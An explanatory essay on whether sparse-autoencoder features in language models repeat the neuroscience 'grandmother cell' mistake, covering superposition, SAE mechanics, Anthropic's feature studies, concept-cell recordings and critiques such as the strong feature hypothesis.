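# Do sparse-autoencoder features repeat the grandmother-cell mistake?

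## Grandmother cells, population codes and sparse autoencoders

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that stands for one concept by itself, such as one particular grandmother. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are tools for studying artificial neural networks. They describe a network's activity as a sum of directions, and researchers usually interpret each direction as one concept. Critics say this repeats the grandmother-cell mistake with directions in place of neurons.

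### Where the term came from

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke that Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told his students. In it, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, even if she appears upside down or in a caricature. He removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is but cannot remember his own. The surgeon then studies grandmother cells. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) dates the story to about 1969 in the text but to 1967 in the abstract. The later date fits better with Roth's novel, which came out in 1969, and *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) also gives 1969.

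A serious version of the idea already existed, though Lettvin did not know of it. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed neurons he called gnostic. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to more and more specific patterns, and Konorski extended this progression to single neurons for faces, hands, emotional expressions and places. He expected the neurons for each category to cluster in a particular area of the cortex, so that damage there would take away the ability to recognise that category. Gross treats gnostic neurons and grandmother cells as virtually the same. Barwich thinks that they differ and that conflating them did harm. Writers on grandmother cells often switched between a cell for *my* grandmother and a cell for *any* grandmother. A person can also reject grandmother cells without rejecting every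 scheme in which single cells carry a meaning.

Neither version requires that only one cell stand for grandmother. Lettvin's surgeon had to remove thousands of cells, and Gross notes that many cells could share the same response, so losing one or two would do no harm. The distinctive claim is that each cell means something on its own, regardless of what the other cells are doing.

This makes the grandmother cell an extreme case of a *localist code*, in which each unit by itself stands for one thing. The alternative is a *population code*, in which the joint activity of many units represents each thing. The invented numbers below show three units coding three people under each code.

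| Person in view | Localist code (units 1, 2, 3) | Population code (units 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 |
| Neighbour | 0, 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 |
| Postman | 0, 0, 1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 |

In the localist code, activity in unit 1 means only the grandmother. In the population code, a value of 0.9 in unit 1 could mean the grandmother or the neighbour, so an observer has to check another unit to know which. If unit 1 is lost, the localist code can no longer signal the grandmother, but the two remaining values in the population code are still enough to distinguish all three people.

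### Activation vectors, directions and superposition

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, also called neurons. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every unit in a layer has a numerical value for each token. The list of these values for one layer and one token is the *activation vector*. For a layer of 512 units, this vector can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space, just as two numbers can be treated as a point on a sheet of paper.

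A *direction* in this space is a fixed pattern of weights over all the units. To find how far an activation vector extends along a direction, multiply each unit's activity by its weight and add the products. If two units have activities 3 and 1 and the direction has weights 0.6 and 0.8, the result is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of one on itself and zero on every other unit. Asking what a neuron stands for therefore means asking about one of infinitely many directions, and there may be no good reason to prefer that one.

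Some of the other directions do seem to carry meaning. In networks that turn words into vectors, the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" lands near the one for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks represent many concepts (the weak form) or all concepts (the strong form) as directions.

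Single neurons have proved hard to interpret because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to only one concept is *monosemantic*.

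The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. A layer of 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the directions can overlap somewhat, it has room for many more, and each neuron then takes part in many of them. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a network small enough to inspect completely, which had to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the concepts were rarely present, it kept more of them, in overlapping directions. With overlap, an active concept makes its neighbours look slightly active too, but rare concepts are seldom active together, and the network can filter out small amounts of noise by setting weak signals to zero.

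It is less certain how far this applies to large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, still classes superposition in such models as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron comes on for only one kind, and about 0.7 if it comes on for two unrelated kinds. Training lowers the loss, so the neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. This example and their failed attempts to train networks with monosemantic neurons persuaded the group to leave the network as it was and look for meaningful directions after training.

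### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns such directions from examples. Researchers run a language model over a large body of text and record the activation vectors at one place inside the model. The SAE is trained to turn each vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and to rebuild the vector from that list.

Write h for the activation vector and z for the longer list. The *encoder* computes

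z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc contains one row of weights for each entry of z. Multiplying a row by h gives a number that is large when h matches the pattern in that row. The constants in b_enc shift these numbers up or down and so act as thresholds. The function σ is, in the original design, a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The *decoder* then computes

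ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activation vectors. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in z, sums the results and adds the constant vector b_dec. A *feature* is one unit of the SAE together with its direction, a *concept* is what people take the feature to stand for, and the *dictionary* is the whole set of directions. A dictionary normally has more directions than the layer has units, often many times more.

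Training adjusts all the weights so as to lower the average, over many tokens, of the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

The left-hand term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. The penalty uses this sum instead of the more natural count of active features because the count does not change when a weight moves slightly, so it cannot be used to work out which way to adjust the weights. An SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the directions or by including the length in the penalty.

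A case with two units and three features shows the parts at work. Let the three directions point 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the network uses d₁ for Arabic script, d₂ for DNA sequences and d₃ for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Let the rows of the encoder equal these directions, and let the constants be zero. A token of Arabic text has h = (2, 0). Multiplying h by the three rows gives 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns these into z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × d₁ = (2, 0), so the squared error is zero and the penalty is 2λ.

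Other lists would rebuild the same vector. The three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts, so z = (3, 1, 1) also gives (2, 0), but its penalty is 5λ. Both lists have the same squared error, so the one with a single active feature has the lower loss because its penalty is smaller. The penalty also shrinks activations. With λ = 0.1, an activation of 1.95 instead of 2 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so the loss is lower when the activation is slightly too small. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A top-k SAE, for example, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero.

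If Arabic script and DNA are both present with strength 1, the activation vector h is d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives z = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the rebuilt vector is half the correct length because the two directions partly cancel. If all three concepts are present with equal strength, h is (0, 0), the same as if none were present. Two units can therefore represent three concepts only if the concepts rarely occur together.

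In this example, neither unit is dedicated to a single concept. Unit 1 is positive for Arabic script and negative for the other two concepts, so h has the form of a population code, while z has one entry per concept and looks like the localist code in the table. Much of the dispute over SAEs concerns whether z describes something in the network or is only a convenient way of writing h down. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic, though they thought that finding similar features in separately trained networks was evidence that the features are real.

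The loss has no term for concepts or for what the language model later does with the activation vector. Leaving out the later computation is useful because researchers can then use it as a separate check on whether a feature affects the model's output as its supposed meaning would suggest.

### How people name a feature

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and the SAE, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and look for what the top passages have in common. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) shows examples from the top 20 texts for each feature it discusses. In the paper's largest dictionary, feature 31,164,353 activated most strongly on text that essentially always referred to the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers named it after the bridge. It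 activated more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

The method can mislead about weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues point out that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you read only the top examples. They therefore drew examples evenly from the whole range of activation strengths, and one of them scored the examples without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. A score above 8 meant that the meaning was fairly clear, by a standard the group admits is subjective. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not even form a guess. These results rest on one person's judgment of a small sample, 162 features and neurons in total.

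The group also automated the work. Anthropic's language model Claude read passages that activated a feature, wrote a short explanation, and then predicted from the explanation alone how strongly the feature would respond to new text. Its predictions were much better for features than for neurons. In a related test, Claude used the same explanations to identify tokens that a feature or neuron makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

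### The results of 2023 and 2024

Two studies from Anthropic made the method famous. For the 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues chose roughly the simplest language model they could not already explain, with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from it, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and closely analysed one with 4,096.

Their best-documented feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature did not correspond to any single neuron. Its direction gave a sizeable weight to 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity followed it most closely responded to a mixture of languages other than English. The researchers also searched for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 strongest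 examples and found only one, which had just one such example. When they switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, and when they held it at its highest observed value, the model wrote text that fitted the label. In a second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, they found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature.

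They picked this feature because Arabic characters are easy to identify by computer, so it shows what an SAE can find but is weak evidence about the typical feature. Other features also respond to Arabic script. For instance, the main feature did not activate on the Arabic prefix that corresponds to "the", but another feature did.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others, which suggests that the clearer features partly reflect what the real model had learned, not just the statistics of the text. To judge the dictionary as a whole, they replaced the layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction. This made the model's predictions worse by 21% of the amount that removing the layer would have. With the largest dictionary,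 the figure was 5.5%. They advised treating such percentages with caution, since the last few points may depend on a very long tail of rare features.

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model that people actually used, Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They took activation vectors from halfway through the model and trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the reconstructed vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Larger dictionaries had more unused features. In the largest, about 65% of the features never became active in a test of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

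Many of the features were far more abstract than those of 2023. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to mistakes in code, including division by zero and a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. Forcing this feature up made Sonnet answer correct code with an invented error message, and forcing it down made Sonnet give the result that faulty code would have produced without the fault.

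Templeton and colleagues again compared features with neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations. They also found it harder to show that a feature activates whenever its concept is present than to show that the concept is present whenever the feature activates strongly.

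Barez and colleagues write that by 2026 SAEs had become a standard tool for extracting features, but had systematic failure modes that weaken the claims people base on them. They also write that the original design, with its λ penalty, was by then mainly a baseline for newer designs.

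## What was wrong with the grandmother-cell idea

The grandmother-cell idea combines five claims about single units. Each can be true or false without the others, and each can also apply to directions instead of neurons.

- **Fixed inventory.** There is a settled list of concepts, and the brain has one unit, or one set of duplicate units, for each.
- **Completeness.** The units on the list are enough to represent whatever a person can perceive or think about.
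- **A unit for each whole object.** Some units stand for grandmother herself, in addition to any that stand for her nose, her voice or her white hair.
- **Meaning readable in isolation.** An observer can tell from one unit whether the thing it stands for is present, without checking any other unit.
- **Causal work done by the single unit.** The unit's own activity makes a person recognise grandmother, so a person who lost the unit and its duplicates would no longer recognise her.

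### Who claimed what

Different authors defended different parts of the grandmother-cell idea. Konorski held that there are units for whole objects and that recognition depends on them, so he expected people who lost these units to lose the matching kind of recognition. Lettvin's joke depends on the same two claims, because the surgeon removes Portnoy's concept of his mother by removing cells.

In 1972, the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed an alternative in *Single Units and Sensation*, which he summed up in five "dogmas". One was that the sensory system is organized to represent the stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. Another was that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word. He called these neurons cardinal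 cells, in contrast to the single "pontifical" cell of an older proposal, since the church has one pope but many cardinals. A scene activates several cardinal cells at once, much as a sentence uses several words. Seeing grandmother might activate one cell for an old woman, one for spectacles and one for a smile. Barlow thus kept completeness and readable meaning without requiring a separate unit for each object. He later went further, and *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) quotes him as writing in 2009 that grandmother cells exist and "can now be recorded from and studied reliably".

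Also in 2009, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers tried to revive the idea in *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells*. His key claim was that a neuron codes for one familiar thing, does not directly contribute to the representation of anything else, and has an output that an observer can interpret. He conceded that no single neuron codes for grandmother crying, or for a whole proposition such as "Have a nice day", which the brain builds from several local representations. Thomas and French (2016) list these concessions with approval in *Grandmother cells*.

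Asim Roy, a researcher in information systems, sets a weaker criterion for localist cells than Bowers does. In *A theory of the brain* (2012), he requires only that a localist cell have "meaning and interpretation" by itself. He regards grandmother cells as a special case in which the meaning is a complex concept.

### Neurons that respond to one person

The best-known evidence comes from people with epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in eight patients to find where their seizures began. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, used the electrodes to record from the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. When a picture set off a response, the researchers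 later showed the patient three to eight different views of the same person or thing. They recorded 993 units in these later sessions, of which 343 were single neurons and 650 were groups of neurons whose signals they could not separate.

Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. These units responded to an average of only 2.8% of the pictures, and 51 of them responded to different views of the same person or thing. One neuron fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself but did not respond significantly to the other 80 pictures, including some of her with the actor Brad Pitt. Another fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in her Catwoman costume, and her written name. A third recording site responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the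 Opera House, so the response matched what the patient thought the pictures showed.

Quian Quiroga calls such neurons *concept cells* in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*. The 2005 study rejected the idea that they are grandmother cells, despite the close resemblance, for three reasons. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or objects. The sessions lasted about half an hour, so the researchers could test only a tiny fraction of the things a patient might know. And if each neuron responded to only one thing, the researchers would have been very lucky to find it so often.

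If each neuron responded to only one person or thing, the researchers would have needed a lot of luck to find as many responses as they did. Suppose, for illustration, that a person knows 10,000 people and things. A set of 94 pictures would then contain the right one for about one neuron in a hundred, but the researchers got responses from more than one unit in eight. That gap is large, though the comparison is rough. The researchers had chosen many of the pictures because they had drawn responses earlier that day, and most units were groups of neurons.

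The group made the point more formally in *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008). They estimated that a familiar thing activates about two in every 1,000 of the region's roughly one billion neurons, or about two million, and that each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 things. Bowers replied that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be views of one person. In their 2010 answer to him, *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland show that this is impossible if the estimate is right. By that estimate, a neuron responds to at least 0.2% of all distinct stimuli. If those stimuli were all views of a single thing, a person could recognise at most 1 ÷ 0.002 = 500 things, which is far too few.

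Such a code is *sparse*, meaning that only a few neurons are active at once, but each helps represent several things. Barwich argues that sparse coding is a different theory from the grandmother cell, not a softened version of it. The grandmother cell was supposed to sit at the top of the visual hierarchy, whereas concept cells seem to reflect learned associations. Neurons that responded to Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. When patients saw a picture that blended Bill Clinton with George Bush, concept cells responded according to which man the patient reported seeing.

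In more recent recordings, some neurons responded to several people who looked alike. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 12 patients who were shown 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 neurons that fired often enough to analyse, 155 distinguished between identities. Of these, 53 responded to a single celebrity and 102 to several, about 2.5 on average. The researchers then used an artificial network trained on faces to arrange the photographs by visual likeness. For 42 of the 102 neurons, the celebrities it responded to all fell in one region of this arrangement, meaning that they shared features such as skin tone or eye shape.

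The researchers also asked some patients how closely they associated the celebrities with one another. Of the neurons they classified on both measures, 16 followed visual likeness only, 6 followed association only, 21 followed both and 19 followed neither. The neurons that followed visual likeness conflict with the view of Rey, Gori and colleagues in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that neurons in the medial temporal lobe tend not to represent sensory features. The 53 neurons with a single preferred celebrity are not clear grandmother cells either, since a neuron with one preferred celebrity out of 50 may have others among the people it was never tested on.

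Plaut and McClelland had made the same objection to an older study of monkeys, in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. A localist has to explain what the other 849 neurons are for, and the natural answer is that they code for faces the monkeys did not see. But then the selective neuron might also have responded to some of those unseen faces. Researchers would have to test a neuron on every possible stimulus to prove that it codes for only one.

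### How many things there are

A localist code needs a new unit for each new thing, so 20 units that are either on or off can represent only 20 things. A population code can use the same unit in the patterns for many things. If each pattern has three active units, 20 units can represent 1,140 things, and allowing any pattern raises that to more than a million.

The brain has enough neurons to give every familiar person a set of their own, but not enough to do the same for every combination of things a person can see or think. Suppose someone knows 1,000 people, can tell apart 10 moods and remembers 100 places. One unit for each combination would take a million units, while separate units for people, moods and places would take 1,110. Bowers accepts this, so he doesn't propose a neuron for grandmother crying. But then single units no longer represent everything a person can see or think. Grandmother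 crying in the kitchen is a pattern across several units, even if each of them has a clear meaning.

Plaut and McClelland think localist theories have a worse problem, which more neurons would not solve. A localist theory has to say what counts as one thing. A grandmother is an easy case because she is one person whom her grandchild meets repeatedly. Their harder example is a piece of toast that Bowers might have eaten for breakfast on 28 February 2009. He would have encountered that piece only once, so he could not have recognised it with a unit trained by earlier encounters with it. The same applies to most of the individual dogs, cars and tulips that people see.

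The localist can reply that the unit stands for toast in general. But toast differs in its bread, how it is sliced, how brown it is and what is on it. The localist must decide which of these kinds get their own units, and however long the list, some pieces that share a unit will differ in a way that matters in some situation. Alternatively, the localist can give every remembered piece of toast its own unit and say that a new piece activates many of them together. Plaut and McClelland answer that recognition then depends on many units, none of which stands for the new piece, so the theory is no longer localist. In a population code, two kinds of toast can have patterns that mostly overlap, and experience can reduce the overlap as the difference becomes more important or increase it as the difference becomes less important.

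Roy's later evidence answers only part of this objection. He cites human neurons that respond to whole categories, such as animals, faces and houses, and "nest cells" in mice that fire when the mouse sees a nest or a bed, wherever it is. These findings show that some classes have specialised cells, but they don't provide a rule for which classes do.

### What happens without the selective neurons

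A neuron can respond to grandmother without helping anyone recognise her. Thomas and French compare such a neuron to a light on a food-serving machine. The machine takes measurements such as a customer's weight and blood sugar, then serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. The light turns red for pie and green for salad, and it always matches the food, but the machine would serve the same food if someone removed the bulb.

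Their main evidence is an experiment by Elizabeth Thomas, Marc Van Hulle and Rufin Vogels, which they date to 2002. It used recordings from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, made while monkeys sorted pictures into trees and non-trees. The researchers gave the recordings to a Kohonen network, a simple learning program that groups similar patterns, and it identified the category correctly 83% of the time. The program did not do significantly worse without the 57 neurons that responded only to trees or only to non-trees. It did much worse without 49 neurons that responded to both categories but preferred one.

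This happened because each selective neuron responded to few pictures. On an index of the proportion of pictures that a neuron responds to, the selective neurons averaged 0.15, compared with 0.37 for all the recorded neurons. None responded to every member of its category, so a silent tree neuron was poor evidence that the monkey was not looking at a tree. A broadly tuned neuron provided only weak evidence about each picture, but it did so for many more pictures, and the program could combine that evidence.

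The researchers removed the selective neurons only from the data set, not from the monkeys' brains. The experiment therefore shows only that the information was also available in other neurons, not which neurons the monkeys used. The selective neurons also weren't good examples of grandmother cells, since each covered only part of its category.

Thomas and French argue that if recognising a person depended on only a small group of cells, some patients with brain damage should be unable to recognise one person but still recognise everyone else. They know of no such case. In a review of 79 case studies, the losses concerned broad classes, most often living things. A localist can answer that the duplicates of each cell are spread out, so no small injury destroys them all. Thomas and French think this unlikely because neurons with similar preferences usually lie close together. That is true of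 the visual areas they mention, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues found units that responded consistently to one person or thing in all four parts of the medial temporal lobe that they recorded from.

The same study supports Thomas and French more strongly when it notes that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures. The most famous grandmother-like neurons are in this region, so they are probably not needed to see what is in a picture, whatever they do for memory.

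### Mixed selectivity

Other evidence comes from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and following rules. Many neurons there have *mixed selectivity*, meaning they respond to combinations of things, such as a particular object during a particular task. In *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2013), Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analyzed recordings of such neurons from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. For one aspect of the task at a time, they removed each neuron's own preference for that aspect from the data but left the responses to combinations. They could still work out that aspect from the whole population.

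A made-up example with two neurons shows how this is possible. A monkey has to either recognise or recall an object, which is either a cup or a key.

| Task and object | Neuron X | Neuron Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise, cup | 1 | 0 |
| Recognise, key | 0 | 1 |
| Recall, cup | 0 | 0 |
| Recall, key | 1 | 1 |

Neurons X and Y are each active in half of the recognition cases and half of the recall cases, so neither alone indicates the task. The pair always does, because exactly one of them is active in recognition and either both or neither in recall.

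Such mixing also makes it easier for other neurons to use the information. A simple downstream neuron might only be able to multiply each input by a weight, add up the results, and fire if the total is high enough. No choice of weights for X and Y would make it fire in recognition and stay silent in recall. Adding a neuron Z that is active only for recall with a key solves this, because X + Y − 2Z is 1 for both recognition cases and 0 for both recall cases. The third neuron gives the activity another dimension. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains that the number of distinctions such a simple readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the experiment by Rigotti and colleagues, the number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that they relied on the mixing.

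According to *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, mixed codes also represent information more reliably, even when no task requires the combinations. A brain can therefore benefit from neurons whose meaning an observer cannot read one at a time. But not all neurons are mixed. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports recordings from monkeys that compared numbers. Some prefrontal neurons responded only to the number or only to the decision, while others responded to mixtures.

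### The defence of localist coding

Bowers and Roy do not accept that such findings refute localist coding. Much of the argument concerns a computer model of reading that James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981. It has units for letter strokes, for letters in each position and for whole words. The word "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur", but it also somewhat activates the unit for "blue". Bowers concludes that a unit can respond to several things and still code for one. Neurons that respond to several people would then be compatible with a localist code.

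Plaut and McClelland reply that Bowers never defines "codes for". They suggest that he must be referring to where the network stores its knowledge, which is in the connections between units, not in their activity. In a localist model, only one unit's connections store the fact that "time" is a word, so the model no longer recognizes the word if that unit is deleted. This reading makes sense of the localist position, but it also makes recordings much less useful as evidence for it, because in both localist and distributed codes one thing activates several units and one unit responds to several things. For the same reason, recordings are limited as evidence against localist codes, so Bowers has some reason to say that his critics have not refuted him.

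Bowers also argued that highly selective neurons are evidence against distributed models, which he took to need many active units with no clear meaning. Plaut and McClelland deny that their approach requires this. A network that learns a task where similar inputs need similar outputs tends to use many units at once. A network that learns arbitrary pairings, as in recognising words or faces, tends to use few, because overlapping patterns would cause confusion. Selective neurons can therefore arise in a distributed network without anyone designing them.

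Roy instead uses the reading model to argue that a unit can respond to many things at one level and still have one meaning at a lower level. The unit for the letter T responds to every word with a T in that position, but it plainly means T. Plaut and McClelland agree about the model and describe its letter units as localist for letters but distributed for words. Real neurons are harder to interpret because they have no labels. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, describe a neuron that fired for a spider and a snake but not for other animals. It might mean "frightening animal", or it might have two meanings. An imaginative observer can find a single label for almost any pair, so the claim that each neuron has one meaning is hard to test.

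Roy's best evidence is a 2010 experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues. They found four neurons in each patient that each responded to a different picture. The patient then saw two of the pictures superimposed and tried to make one more visible by thinking about it, while a computer adjusted the display according to the neurons' firing. Patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials (69%). Roy argues that one cell's firing was enough to determine what the patient was thinking about, and that the cell's meaning would have been the same whatever the other three responded to. But the computer compared firing rates and had only a few possibilities to choose between. If a neuron responds to 50 or more things in ordinary life, its firing narrows down what the person is seeing or thinking about but does not identify it.

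Barwich and Roy disagree about whether all this amounts to a failure. Barwich argues that the term "grandmother cell" never acquired a precise meaning or a mechanism, and that defenders such as Roy keep it alive by adjusting the definition to fit new findings. She does not claim that anyone disproved grandmother cells. In a 2020 commentary on Barwich, Roy replied that concept cells and grandmother cells have the same defining properties, including selectivity, abstractness and responses across different senses, so any argument against one applies to the other. He added that a concept cell cannot belong to a sparse population code, because it has a meaning of its own and a single neuron in a population code, by definition, does not.

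This last argument is weaker than Roy wants, because it treats a question of degree as one of definition. A neuron that responds to Aniston, Kudrow and some other people carries a good deal of information by itself and more in combination with other neurons. Roy also cites an estimate that 40% of medial temporal lobe cells are of this abstract kind. In the 2005 recordings, units that responded consistently to one person or thing made up 39% of the units that responded to any picture, but only 5% of all units recorded.

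### What remains of the five claims

The claims of fixed inventory and completeness failed for single neurons. Neither Bowers nor Roy gives a rule for which things get a unit, and Bowers says that groups of units represent combinations. It remains plausible that the brain has specialised neurons for some familiar things and that experience determines which ones.

The claim that each whole object has its own unit also holds for only some objects. Some neurons respond to a particular person across photographs, drawings and written names, which a theory with neurons only for parts and simple visual features would not predict. But most of the identity neurons that Cao and colleagues found responded to more than one person, and the responses of many of them depended on appearance.

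The causal claim has little support, but no one has tested it directly. A direct test would require silencing every neuron in a living brain that responds to a particular person, then seeing whether recognition of that person disappears.

Researchers still disagree about whether a neuron's meaning can be read from that neuron alone. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that some single neurons carry a lot of information about what a person is seeing or thinking. How much an observer can conclude from one of these neurons depends on what else it responds to and how many possibilities the observer has to rule out.

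## The charge that one direction per concept repeats the mistake

Each of the five claims about neurons has a counterpart about SAE features. The charge against SAEs is that researchers changed the unit from the neuron to the direction but kept the claims. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues presented features as "better units of analysis than individual neurons". A critic can agree and still think researchers wrongly expect the same things of the new units.

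| Claim | About neurons | About SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed inventory | The brain has a settled list of concepts, with a neuron for each | The network has a settled list of concepts, with a direction for each |
| Completeness | The neurons on the list can represent everything a person perceives or thinks | A large enough dictionary describes everything the network represents |
| A unit for each whole object | Some neurons stand for grandmother | Some features stand for the Golden Gate Bridge |
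| Meaning readable in isolation | One neuron shows whether grandmother is present | One feature's strongest passages show what it means |
| Causal work done by the single unit | The neuron's activity produces recognition | The feature's activity produces the behaviour that its label suggests |

The charge has no single author. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) argues against several of the claims in the right-hand column without mentioning grandmother cells. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tell the history of gnostic cells as a warning, but make only limited claims about SAEs.

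The charge is strongest for the old objections that had little to do with cells. Plaut and McClelland used the example of a piece of toast to ask which things get a unit of their own, and anyone who assigns concepts to directions has to answer that question too. Superposition gives a layer more directions than units, but the toast problem is not a shortage of units, so more directions would not obviously solve it.

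The theory behind SAEs also comes close to assuming a grandmother-cell code. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks" in which every concept has its own neuron. For the two-unit layer that stores Arabic script, DNA and base64, the imagined larger network would have a localist code, with one neuron for each of the three. The real network's population code would then be a compressed version of that localist code, and the SAE would recover the original. If Plaut and McClelland are right, the brain contains no such original, and a critic can suspect the same of language models.

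The neuron that fired for Jennifer Aniston seemed to have one meaning partly because the patient saw fewer than 100 pictures. Someone who names a feature from the 20 passages that activate it most strongly also relies on a small and unusual sample. Researchers can check a feature more thoroughly, though, by running the language model on billions of tokens and looking at weaker activations too.

### The strong feature hypothesis

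Smith works on SAEs at Google DeepMind, though he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. "Strong feature hypothesis" is his name for two assumptions combined.

One is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all or nearly all of the concepts a network uses are directions. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak form, that some or many are, but he warns against assuming from these examples that the rest of the network works the same way. In a later comment he stood by his view of the weak form but conceded that it may be a bit of a leap, since the evidence mostly shows that researchers can often find examples. Researchers do not always say which form they mean. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), for example, states the hypothesis as the claim that the intermediate layers of language models "store features linearly", without specifying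 whether this means some features or all of them.

The other, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, is that each direction stands for something a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network. Neither this assumption nor the linear representation hypothesis implies the other. A network could store everything as directions, many of which make no sense to people, or it could store only concepts that people understand, but in a more complicated form than directions. If both assumptions hold, a large enough list of features completely describes the network.

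"Monosemantic" is also hard to define. Smith asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler than "dog". People can split or merge many concepts, so it is unclear which of them a network should have a direction for. This is close to the problem with toast. Smith accepts that a particular direction can be more monosemantic than a particular neuron, but he doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts that a network could match one by one.

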